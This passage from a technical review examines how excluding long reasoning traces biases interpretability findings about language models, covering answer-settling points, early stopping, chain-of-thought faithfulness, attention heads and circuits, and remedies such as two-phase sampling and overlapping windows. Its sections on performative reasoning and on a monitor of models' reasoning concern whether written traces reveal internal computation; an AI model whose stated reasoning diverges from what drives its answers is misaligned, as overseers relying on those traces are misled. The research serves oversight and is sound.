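Exclusion for length is unlikely to explain the high scores on MMLU. The cap for DeepSeek-R1 was 30,000 tokens, and the confidence analysis covers 522 of the 528 test questions for that model and 514 for GPT-OSS-120B. Exclusion is harder to rule out for GPQA-Diamond, because the test set had only 157 of the 198 questions. Another 19 went into an experiment on retraining the probes, so up to 22 could be missing for other reasons, including length.

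### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measure different things, since the boundary is a position in the trace and the performativity score compares two rates of increase. A score near zero means that the reader improves no faster than the probe, which could happen whether the model settles early or late. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe was still somewhat ahead of the reader.

The choice of models and questions also affects the findings. In Boppana and colleagues' own results, scores on GPQA-Diamond differ between models by 0.215, about as much as GPT-OSS-120B's scores differ between its two datasets (0.208). With only two models in the main comparison, they had little chance to detect an effect of model family. Scalena and colleagues tested three families but had no set of easy recall questions, so their datasets covered a narrower range of difficulty.

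They also deliberately filtered out questions that need no reasoning, which narrows the range further. If DeepSeek-R1 was usually right when it was confident from the start, the filter would have removed most of those traces. In an invented example, a model can immediately answer half the questions in an easy set and a tenth of those in a hard set. The traces for these questions are 100% redundant, and the rest are 50% redundant. Average redundancy is therefore 75% in the easy set and 55% in the hard one. After the filter, it is 50% in both, and difficulty appears to have no effect.

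A third study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does not fully support either conclusion. It tested nine models on seven sets of questions. At each step, the researchers used the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate layers as if they were its last, to judge whether the model already favoured the correct answer. They then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps. Average agreement varied more across question sets (from 27% on a planning task to 78% on GPQA-Diamond) than across models (from 50% to 73%).

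This suggests that the questions matter more than the model, but the pattern is irregular. On MMLU-Pro, four models had agreement of about 90% and the other five had 25% or less. Both groups included Qwen2.5 models, of different sizes. High agreement is also ambiguous, because a step counts as agreement if the model doesn't favour the correct answer and hasn't written it. A model that fails on hard questions can have high agreement for this reason.

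### What changes when capped traces stay in the data

Among available studies, *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026), which examines how to shorten reasoning, comes closest to testing the effect of dropping long traces. Lorup forced an answer every 2,048 tokens in traces by Qwen3.5-9B and by Concise-9B, a version of the same model retrained to write less. A trace counted as settled from the first forced answer after which every later one matched the final answer. Lorup kept traces that hit the cap of about 32,800 tokens and used the answer forced at the cap as their final answer.

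Qwen3.5-9B answered 73% of questions correctly on the harder of the two main question sets and 86% on the easier one. On the harder set, 65% of its tokens came after the settling point in traces that ended with a right answer, compared with 59% in those that ended with a wrong answer and only 36% in those that hit the cap. On the easier set, the figures were 67%, 59% and 53%.

On the harder set, 213 of Qwen3.5-9B's 1,276 traces hit the cap. Dropping them would have removed 17% of the traces and 34% of the tokens.

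| Share of tokens after the settling point | All traces | Without capped traces (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, harder set | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, easier set | 64% | 66% |
| Concise-9B, harder set | 41% | 45% |
| Concise-9B, easier set | 48% | 49% |

Dropping the capped traces would overstate Qwen3.5-9B's redundancy on the harder set by about 9 percentage points. The difference between the two question sets would shrink from about 10 points to 2.5 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 7 to 4 for Concise-9B, while the difference between the two models on the harder set would grow from 13 points to 19. Difficulty would therefore look less important and the choice of model more important, which is the direction in which Scalena and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues disagree.

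That doesn't show that excluding traces caused their disagreement. Lorup's two models share an architecture, the question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, and a token cap removes different traces than a memory limit does. The filter against easy questions and the choice of datasets could explain the disagreement on their own. No study appears to have repeated the commitment-boundary analysis with the missing traces restored.

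The final answers of the capped traces are also provisional. When Lorup let these traces continue to 80,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B gained 32 correct answers on the harder set. In the traces that gained a correct answer, the model had not settled on its eventual answer at the cap. In others, the extra tokens may have only repeated a settled answer, so the share for complete traces could be higher or lower than 36%.

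### The likely direction of the bias

Going by this evidence, dropping long traces probably makes reasoning look more redundant than it is. Other results on hard problems also suggest this. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), 43.5% of the traces that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote for AIME problems did not converge within the token limit and showed no sign of approaching convergence. If the model's answer was still changing when these traces ended, they have no redundant part by Lorup's definition.

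*How Much Thinking is Enough?* found less redundancy on harder problems in all four models it tested. Between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH-500, the redundant share of steps fell from 73% to 46% for a distilled DeepSeek model and from 95% to 85% for QwQ-32B. The study counted only correct traces under a cap of 8,192 tokens. These rules probably excluded the most traces from the hardest problems, so the true decline could be steeper.

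Other evidence goes against the prediction. In the same study, the models with the longest traces, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, also had the most redundant reasoning. Berdoz and colleagues found that longer traces contained more checking relative to the steps that supported the solution, with a correlation of 0.53. If most of that checking comes after the model has settled, dropping long traces would make reasoning look less redundant than it is. In *APR* (2026), a study of how to train models to write less, 23.2% of the responses that ran out of tokens already contained the right answer, and on average 60.9% of the reasoning in those responses was redundant.

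The definition of settling can bias the result in one direction. Suppose a researcher forces an answer at ten evenly spaced points in a trace. The correct answer is 12, and the forced answers are 5, 12, 5, 7, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 and 12. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* takes the first correct answer as the critical point, which makes 80% of this trace redundant. Lorup's definition requires all later answers to agree, which makes 50% redundant. If the model had answered 13 at the ninth point, the first figure would still be 80%, but the second would be zero.

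A longer trace usually has more stopping points, so it has more chances for a lucky early answer and for a late mistake. Long traces will tend to look more redundant under the first definition and less redundant under the second, even if the underlying process is the same. This may partly explain the low figure for Lorup's capped traces. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a definition as strict as Lorup's on arithmetic problems, requiring every later forced answer to be correct, and found that models settled near the end of the trace.

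The prediction also concerns only the loss of long traces. Filtering out questions that need no reasoning removes fully redundant traces, which lowers the average share after the boundary. The published share could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for all of a model's traces. For traces in which reasoning changes the answer, only the other exclusions matter, and the prediction is that the published share is too high.

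The prediction that boundaries come relatively later in the dropped traces would be wrong if analysing those traces on a larger GPU showed boundaries at the same relative position as in the kept ones, or earlier. Researchers could partly check this with the existing data by comparing the boundary's relative position in longer and shorter attempts at the same question, using the same definition and the same number of stopping points for each. If the boundary didn't move later as attempts got longer, that would count against the prediction.

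### Savings from stopping early

A study that overestimates redundancy also overestimates how much computation a model could save by stopping once it has settled on its answer. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 traces to detect when a model has settled. Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy of complete traces. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

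The same method saved 35% of tokens on GPQA-Diamond, 25% on the AIME and 6% on the logic puzzles. The logic puzzles, where savings were smallest, had by far the longest traces of the three datasets for which the study gives lengths. These figures are averages over traces, but the cost of running a model depends on total tokens, so a few very long traces with little to save could considerably lower the real benefit.

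Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast with difficulty. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and preserved 97% of its performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% with the same relative loss. (The study's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%.)

Leaving out long traces can also hide how much accuracy is lost by stopping too soon. The final answer isn't known in advance, so a practical stopping rule has to rely on signs such as repeated agreement. When Lorup stopped Qwen3.5-9B after three matching forced answers in a row, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on the easier set and 9.2 on the harder one. Stopping every trace at its true settling point would not have changed accuracy.

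*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined what early-stopping rules remove. With a rule that saved 32% of tokens, one stop in nine gave an answer the model would later have abandoned. Of these 216 stops, 155 kept the model from correcting a wrong answer, and only 16 preserved a right answer the model would have lost. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a model to predict good stopping points, notes that reasoning after the answer first appears may be needed for self-correction on harder problems. Its examples from AIME 2025 and GPQA had no sharp transition at which to stop.

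If late corrections are more common in dropped traces, tests of early stopping on the kept traces will overstate the savings and understate the loss of accuracy. Evidence against this would be early stopping saving just as much on the dropped traces with no greater loss of accuracy. Some responses in *APR* are a partial counterexample, because they ran out of tokens after already writing the right answer, and stopping them earlier would have raised accuracy.

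### Whether traces are more faithful on harder tasks

The dispute about when a model settles on its answer is part of the broader question of whether models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is hard. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by inserting an error into one step of a correct trace, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. They counted the error as propagated if the final answer became wrong.

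For Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary chat model, errors propagated in 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. The researchers had used a different kind of error in the word problems than in the other two sets, so they also compared numerical errors alone. These propagated 16 times as often in a difficult arithmetic task as in the word problems.

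The pattern held for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but was weaker for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study. Errors propagated less often in that model overall, and it appeared to correct more of them explicitly. A low propagation rate is therefore hard to interpret in a reasoning model, because the model may be ignoring its written steps, or it may be using them and correcting the error.

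Jia and Mu kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, which removed about 42% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions but only 14% of the word problems. If errors propagate more often on the hardest questions, the true difference between easy and hard tasks is larger than the study reports.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises two earlier studies as finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Li and colleagues report something close to the opposite. In their data, agreement between the answer a model favoured internally and the answer it had written so far was often lowest in the settings where written reasoning improved accuracy the most.

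Both can be true because they concern different aspects of faithfulness. A model may need its written steps to find an answer and still reach that answer well before stating it. In Lorup's harder set, 54% of Qwen3.5-9B's tokens came after the settling point, but only 8% came after the model had explicitly stated its final answer and no longer changed it.

If Jia and Mu's pattern extends to long traces, a study that drops long traces on hard questions would probably understate how much answers depend on the written steps. The effect on findings about when a model settles on its answer is harder to predict, because Boppana and colleagues found that text and internal state move together more closely on hard questions, while Li and colleagues found a larger mismatch where reasoning helps most.

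## Findings about attention heads, circuits and links between steps

Most circuit-level findings about reasoning come from short texts, and they could change on the longest traces for four reasons. Attention has to spread over more tokens. Long traces have positions that no experiment tested. They contain more backtracking and other computations that short solutions rarely need. Some measures change with length because of how they are defined, even if the model works the same way throughout.

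Two more studies help show how much this matters. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted single steps of short solutions to find where the steps matter most. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for intermediate results in models that reason in activations instead of text. The table lists them with four studies from earlier sections.

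| Study | Models | Material | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 20 traces from ten mathematics problems | 144 sentences, 4,208 tokens on average |
| Wei and colleagues | Four reasoning models | 3,981 questions from five sets | Up to 100 reasoning units |
| Ye and colleagues | Three chat or coding models | 100 examples for each of three tasks | 8, 12 or 16 steps |
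| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | About 291,000 labelled steps | Short solutions |
| Dura and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32 word problems | Short solutions |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B | Arithmetic problems of one to eight steps | Six latent tokens |

Only the first two studies analysed written traces by reasoning models, so most of the verdicts below are predictions.

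### Receiver heads and diluted attention

Bogdan and colleagues call an attention head a receiver head if it concentrates on a few earlier sentences. To find such heads, they averaged each head's attention for each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They scored each head by the kurtosis of these values, a statistic that is large when a few values are far above the rest.

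Heads that scored high on one half of the problems also tended to score high on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 highest-scoring heads mostly attended to the same sentences, in which the model was planning, expressing doubt or checking its work. A distilled Llama model favoured the same types of sentence.

A longer trace changes these values even if the head behaves in the same way. The attention weights from one token always add up to 1, so each new sentence takes a share of a fixed total. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, two important sentences might each get half of the attention around sentence 20, while ten share it around sentence 100. Closeness to the text that follows partly offsets this for late sentences. The researchers see no reason why the two effects should cancel out, although their exploratory checks found no sign that either invalidated their results.

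Kurtosis can also grow with trace length. Suppose a head gives five sentences the same high value and all others the same low value. The kurtosis is about 27 in a trace of 144 sentences and about 113 in a trace four times as long, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. If the number of high-value sentences grows in proportion to length, the kurtosis stays at about 27. A head's final score is an average over traces, so a few very long traces could dominate it.

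Dropping long traces is less likely to bias the ranking of heads than their scores, because every head processes the same traces. The ranking could still change if long traces contain different kinds of important sentences, such as the start of an attempt that the model later abandons. There is little reason to expect receiver heads to disappear if long traces were included.

Trace length is less likely to bias one finding about these heads. The researchers ran a base model without reasoning training on the same traces, and the most favoured sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the reasoning model's receiver heads as from the base model's. Dilution affects both models because they read the same text. But the distilled Llama model showed no such difference from its base model, so the choice of model is a bigger concern here than trace length.

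### An ablation result with and without unfinished traces

Bogdan and colleagues also switched off receiver heads to see whether accuracy would fall. They used 32 problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, with 16 attempts at each and a cap of 16,384 tokens. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
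|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512, unfinished responses counted as wrong | 27.7% | 37.3% |
| 512, unfinished responses left out | 29% | 39% |

With 512 attention heads turned off, the gap is about ten percentage points and statistically significant whether or not the unfinished responses are included. Dropping capped traces therefore did not change the result of this experiment on a model's components.

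The check was not very demanding, however. If every unfinished response counts as wrong, overall accuracy is the accuracy among finished responses times the share that finished, so the published figures imply that only about 4% or 5% of responses were unfinished in either condition. Leaving out such small and similar shares can hardly change the gap. The result could still shift on AIME problems, where many more traces would reach the cap.

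Switching off 128 heads made no significant difference. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces, some over 10,000 tokens, give the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for the disabled heads. If they are right, the same intervention should do more damage in short traces, and a study limited to short traces would overstate how much the model depends on any one component.

### Links that weaken because there are more pairs

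Wei and colleagues summarise the links within a trace by their score density, the average absolute score over all pairs of units. For a question with $S$ units and an output with $T$ units, it is

$$\text{density} = \frac{\sum_{s,t} |\alpha_{s,t}| + \sum_{\tau<t} |\beta_{\tau,t}|}{ST + T(T-1)/2}$$

where $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the influence of question unit $s$ on output unit $t$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of an earlier output unit $\tau$.

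| Question set | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| MATH500 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.079 | 0.101 | 0.035 | 0.048 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.020 |

Density is highest on the word problems, which have the shortest traces, and generally lowest on GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, which tend to have the longest. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, density on the word problems is 6.5 times that on GPQA-Diamond. A reader could easily conclude that steps in long traces depend less on each other.

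But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units, and most of the added pairs are far apart. In an invented trace, every unit has a score of 1 from the unit before it, 0.5 from the one before that, 0.25 from the next, and so on. Ignoring the question, the density falls from 0.36 with ten units to 0.04 with 100, even though each unit relies on the units just before it in the same way.

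Averaging over more pairs could therefore explain the whole fall. Researchers can check this by multiplying the density by $S + (T-1)/2$, which gives the total influence reaching an average output unit. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this total would be the same on both sets if, for example, a word problem had 4 question units and 13 output units and a GPQA question had 10 and 111. Such counts are plausible under the study's limit of 100 reasoning units, but researchers can't confirm them from the densities alone.

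A related measure in the same study shows the artefact is real. The average influence of a unit on all later units rose steeply towards the end of many traces. Wei and colleagues attribute this rise to the averaging, because a unit near the end has only a few later units, all close by, while an early unit's average includes many distant ones with scores near zero. When they gave nearby units more weight, the steep rise disappeared and the middle of each curve became roughly flat.

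Some of the differences in density are probably real. The two models with the lowest densities also tended to have lower influence scores when the researchers compared units the same distance apart. Qwen3-8B has almost the same density on ZebraLogic as on MATH500, even though the ZebraLogic traces are longer, and its influence scores fade unusually slowly with distance on ZebraLogic. Influence in long traces may sometimes reach further back than one would expect from short traces.

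Adding longer traces would thus almost certainly lower the density, but the drop would be weak evidence about how the model reasons. Scores at a fixed distance are a better basis for comparison, unless the study merged the units of some traces into larger blocks.

Agreement between methods could also look worse in longer traces. Bogdan and colleagues compared their attention-suppression scores with scores from resampling. The average correlation was 0.20 over all pairs of sentences and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. These close pairs make up about 5% of all pairs in a trace of 144 sentences, but only about 1% in a trace of 576. The overall correlation could therefore be lower in longer traces even if the methods agree just as well at every distance.

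Wei and colleagues found that their models relied heavily on the question at first, then less, then more again, with a second peak roughly 50–80% of the way through the output. The researchers interpret this second peak as the model checking its answer against the question. It came later on harder question sets, so including the hardest questions could shift the average curve even later.

Second, their method, AttriCoT, identifies influential units better than attention suppression does. Its lead for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 18% on the word problems, 12% on GPQA-Diamond and only 1% on ZebraLogic. For Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, attention suppression was marginally ahead. The GPQA result shows that long traces alone don't remove AttriCoT's lead, but attention suppression could easily do better on the logic puzzles that the study dropped.

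### Steps beyond the tested range

Ye and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on each step of a written solution. They introduced an error into one step, such as changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, deleted all later steps and had the model answer at once. They then measured how far the correct answer's lead over the best alternative had fallen. If $\text{LD}$ is this lead, the difference between the two tokens' raw scores divided by a constant for each model, their measure is

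$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

A value of 50 means the error halved the lead. A negative value means the error made the model more confident in the correct answer.

The researchers call the step with the highest average the reasoning horizon. They conclude that it consistently comes 70–85% of the way through a solution, and that the last 15–30% of the tokens contribute almost nothing and could be cut.

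| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 8 | Step 6 (75%) | Step 5 (63%) | Step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | Step 11 (92%) | Step 11 (92%) | Step 9 (75%) |
| Logical deduction | 16 | Step 16 (100%) | Step 16 (100%) | Step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine peaks lie between 70% and 85%. One passage of the study gives six steps for the word problems, which would put the peaks for those problems at 83% to 100%. On the deduction task, two models peaked at the last step, so no decline could follow.

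Solutions of 8 to 16 steps are also too short to show whether the horizon is a fixed fraction of the solution or a fixed distance from its end. In these data, zero to five steps follow the peak. If each sentence counts as a step, a fixed fraction would mean that the last 22 to 43 sentences of a 144-sentence trace could be cut, while a fixed distance would mean that at most five could. The advice about how much to cut could therefore be badly wrong for long traces.

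As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a low value at a late step could mean that the model ignores the step, or that the earlier, intact steps were already enough for the answer. The second explanation becomes more likely as solutions get longer and more repetitive. The models could also write only 10 or 30 tokens after the error, which left no room to correct it. A reasoning model partway through a long trace can go back and correct a mistake, as the one in Jia and Mu's experiment often appeared to do.

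Models differ even on solutions of the same length. On the deduction task, errors reduced the correct answer's lead for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, but increased it by about half for Gemma, which was right 99% of the time. The claim of a consistent horizon is therefore weak within the tested range, and the finding could reverse beyond that range.

### Backtracking and recovery from errors

Some computations appear only in long traces. In the problem about the binary digits of a base-16 number, Bogdan and colleagues found what they tentatively describe as a circuit for self-correction. The model first gets 20 digits, and sentence 12 introduces a check of that answer. Sentence 43 gives 19 instead, sentence 65 raises the question of why the two differ, and sentence 66 gives the reason, a leading zero. Blocking attention to sentence 12 had unusually large effects on sentences 43 and 66, and blocking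 attention to sentence 43 had a large effect on sentence 65.

This is one trace, so it doesn't show how common such links are. But the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 could not appear in a solution of ten or twenty steps.

Zhao and colleagues chose a chat model to avoid backtracking. They trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones by the shape of their attribution graphs. Each score below is the chance that a method rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

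| Test set | Best other method | Classifier trained on the same set | Trained only on another set | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 59% | 76% | 46–62% | 65% |
| Arithmetic | 76% | 92% | 55–70% | 91% |
| Grade-school word problems | 63% | 70% | 44–57% | 71% |

The classifier kept its lead on arithmetic expressions with five, seven and ten operators. This suggests that the lead holds as problems grow, but the range tested is narrow, since even the longest solution needs only about ten calculations.

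The fourth column shows that a classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than the best simple method, and some combinations did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. Long reasoning traces differ from short solutions at least as much as word problems differ from arithmetic, so a classifier trained on short solutions might not beat simple methods on long traces. Long traces also contain correct steps that follow an error, which the study removed from its data. Training on all three sets restored most of the lost accuracy, so one classifier might also learn the patterns of long traces if they were in its training data.

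The study's interventions depend less on trace length. For the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. When the researchers set a feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model did the addition first and got the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. There is little reason to expect such a feature to work differently when the same calculation appears inside a long trace, although a reasoning model might have caught the mistake later without help.

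### Heads that carry written reasoning to the answer

Dura and colleagues looked for the attention heads through which a model's written reasoning improves its answer. Inserting a single head's output into a run without reasoning had no meaningful effect, but inserting the outputs of many heads together moved the model's predictions towards those of the run with reasoning. Outputs taken from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random ones did not reproduce it. Switching off the selected heads disrupted the answers.

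The finding that computation is spread across many heads will probably hold for longer traces. Bogdan and colleagues removed 128 heads from a model 28 times as large, with traces of thousands of tokens, and found no significant difference, which suggests the same is true of that model.

It is far less certain which heads are responsible. The effects of single tokens were noisy, so Dura and colleagues averaged them by part of speech, such as verbs or numbers, and selected the heads with the strongest averages. If a head transmits only one decisive number, its average in a solution with five numbers is a fifth of its effect at that number. In a long trace with 500 numbers, the average is 1/500 of that effect, and the head may no longer be selected.

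The experiment also measures only effects on the final answer. In a long trace, a head may matter because it helps the model detect a contradiction thousands of tokens before the answer. When the researchers insert that head's output directly, the answer may not change. The list of important heads could therefore be quite different for long traces.

### Reasoning steps in latent tokens

Length can distort results even where nothing exceeds a memory limit. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied two types of model, Coconut and CODI, that reason in six latent tokens. Each latent token is a set of activations that the model uses as its next input without turning it into a word. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer with or without latent tokens, so the researchers tried to decode the tokens only on the arithmetic problems.

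For each latent token, the researchers listed the ten vocabulary entries that matched it best. They then worked backwards from the answer to see whether the numbers of a known correct solution appeared in a possible order, also accepting numbers from the question. They found a complete solution for 65–93% of the problems that a model answered correctly, depending on the model, and for 24–36% of those it got wrong. They found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2–8% of the time, even when they took the best of five.

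These rates should fall as problems get longer, because a solution counts as not found if even one step is missing. If each step had an independent 90% chance of being found, the search would find 81% of two-step solutions, 59% of five-step solutions and 43% of eight-step solutions. The number of latent tokens also stays at six regardless of the number of steps. A lower rate on longer problems would therefore not be enough to show that the model had switched to a different kind of reasoning. The share of individual steps found would be a fairer measure.

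In a second experiment, the researchers decoded solutions without knowing the correct one. To check a decoded step, they changed a number in the question and looked for the corresponding change in the latent token. For the Coconut model based on GPT-2, they found a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when one of three checks per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to.

This method works only if no number occurs twice in the question or the solution and each number is a single token, so the researchers used a subset of 460 problems. Longer solutions contain more numbers, which makes a repeat more likely, so the filter probably removed them more often than short ones. They also have more steps that must pass the checks, so the verified share would probably be lower on the longer problems.

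## Measuring long traces instead of dropping them

Statistical corrections rely on assumptions about what the dropped traces contain. Measuring some of those traces is often easier than it looks, because a small random sample can represent the rest and many analyses need far less memory than standard code uses.

### A random sample of the long traces

Survey statisticians use two-phase sampling when a measurement is too expensive to make on every unit. They record easily collected information about all the units, then make the expensive measurement on a subsample. *Two-phase rejective sampling and its asymptotic properties* describes this as a cost-effective method for large surveys. For reasoning traces, the easily collected information is the question, length and answer. Researchers can analyse every trace that fits on their usual GPU and a random sample of the longer ones on a larger machine.

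If researchers sample one long trace in five, each sampled trace gets a weight of 5. Every long trace then has some chance of being analysed (positivity), which is not true under a hard cutoff. Researchers can also sample some groups at a higher rate, such as long traces with wrong answers. *Crude incidence in two-phase designs in the presence of competing risks* notes that each stage of sampling may depend on everything observed so far.

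Medical researchers have used this method to find out what happened to patients who stopped attending clinics. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covers 165,464 patients in Zambia, including 28,111 with whom the clinics had lost touch. Health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 of these lost patients by checking records, phoning and visiting. Including the weighted results from this sample raised the estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%.

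The health workers traced patients from a list in random order, in blocks of 25. Researchers who don't know how many long traces they will be able to measure could also work down a randomly ordered list until the budget runs out, without skipping slow traces.

For a quarter of the sampled patients, the health workers could not find out whether the person was alive. Similarly, a sampled trace may be too long even for the larger machine. *Cox model inference for relative hazard and pure risk* treats such losses as another phase of sampling with its own weight. If 18 of 20 sampled traces fit, the weight of each would rise from 5 to 5 × 20/18, or about 5.6. But this assumes that the two traces that didn't fit resemble the other 18, which is doubtful if they are the two longest.

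### A worked example

Suppose a model finishes 1,000 traces, and 100 of them exceed the GPU's memory. The researchers analyse the 900 short traces and a random 20 of the long ones. On average, 60% of a short trace and 30% of a sampled long trace is redundant, with standard deviations of 20 and 25 percentage points. The weighted average is

$$\frac{900 \times 60\% + 20 \times 5 \times 30\%}{1{,}000} = 57\%$$

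Dropping the long traces would give 60%. Adding the 20 sampled traces without weights would give 59.3%, which is hardly better.

For the average over these 1,000 traces, the only uncertainty comes from the 80 long traces that nobody analysed. In percentage points, the standard error is

$$0.1 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{20}} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{20}{100}} = 0.5$$

If the 1,000 traces are themselves a sample of what the model could write, the standard error also has to include ordinary sampling variation. The overall standard deviation is about 22.4 points, so the standard error becomes $\sqrt{22.4^2/1{,}000 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.9. (This treats the traces as independent.)

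Suppose a short trace costs 2 cents to measure. If computation grows with the square of length, a trace five times as long needs about 25 times the computation, which would cost about 50 cents on the same machine. On a machine with twice the hourly price, it would cost about $1.

| Design | Cost | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the 100 long traces | $18 | 60% | 0.7 |
| Analyse 20 of them | $38 | 57% | 0.9 |
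| Analyse all 100 (if they also average 30%) | $118 | 57% | 0.7 |

Sampling 20 long traces removes the bias for an extra $20.

A per-token average needs more long traces. The 100 long traces contain 36% of the tokens, so the per-token average is about 49%, and its standard error for these 1,000 traces is 1.8 points if all traces within a group have the same length. The most efficient sampling rate for a group is proportional to

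$$\frac{\text{weight of one trace in the average} \times \text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{\text{cost of one trace}}}$$

The best sampling rate for long traces is 18% of the rate for short ones when estimating the per-trace average, which is close to the design above, and 88% when estimating the per-token average. Spending the same $38 on 300 random short traces and 32 long ones would reduce the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.4.

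Most studies report several quantities, and the best sample for one may be poor for another. *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators* (Yang, Shepherd and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for medical data. Raking adjusts the weights so that the subsample matches totals already known for everyone. Here, the weights could make the 20 sampled traces match all 100 long ones in total length and number of right answers.

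### Overlapping windows

If no larger machine is available, researchers can divide a long trace into overlapping windows. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, did this to train a model that monitors other models' reasoning. Each window held up to 33,024 tokens, and neighbouring windows overlapped by 6,144. The researchers measured peak memory during a training step on a GPU with 140 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

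| Length of input (tokens) | Whole input at once | In windows |
|---|---|---|
| 49,200 | 39.6 GiB | 29.5 GiB |
| 99,100 | 71.5 GiB | 41.0 GiB |
| 165,500 | 114.0 GiB | 57.9 GiB |
| 208,000 | Out of memory | 65.1 GiB |
| 255,600 | – | 76.7 GiB |

Memory use grew roughly linearly with input length, both with the whole input at once and with windows, but about a third as fast with windows. If the whole-input trend continued, an input of 208,000 tokens would need about 141 GiB, just over the GPU's limit.

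The memory saving is larger for attention maps. For a 16,384-token trace from Qwen3-8B, using windows of 5,000 tokens that overlap by 1,000 would reduce the maps held in memory at once from 618 GB to 58 GB.

But about two-thirds of the token pairs in that trace never share a window, so the analysis misses long-distance links, such as a late check that refers to an early result. Links inside a window can also change, because the model reads the window without the earlier text.

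Combining window scores can introduce another error, because more windows give more chances for a high score. Yan and colleagues score a long trace by averaging its two highest window scores. Suppose each window independently has a 10% chance of a falsely high score. The two highest scores are then both false in 1% of traces with two windows and 26% of traces with ten. In their profile, two windows cover about 49,000 tokens and ten cover about 246,000. They used the same decision threshold for windowed and unwindowed traces.

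Calibrating the method on a short trace requires smaller windows. A 5,000-token window covers all of a 4,000-token trace, so the windowed and full analyses would match exactly, and comparing them wouldn't measure the error that windowing introduces. Windows of about 1,250 tokens would divide that trace in the same proportions as the long one. Researchers should try several window sizes, since the error may depend on the distance between linked tokens as well as the number of windows.

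### Recomputing instead of storing

The idea of recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them comes from research on automatic differentiation, and *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) brought it to neural networks. The software saves results at intervals and recomputes the rest from the nearest saved point (*Dive into Big Model Training*, 2022). With well-chosen intervals, memory grows with the square root of the number of layers.

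To compute gradients in Qwen3-8B, the software could store only the input to each layer and recompute the rest one layer at a time. At 16,384 tokens, this takes about 6.5 GB of memory instead of 60 GB, but requires roughly one more run of the model.

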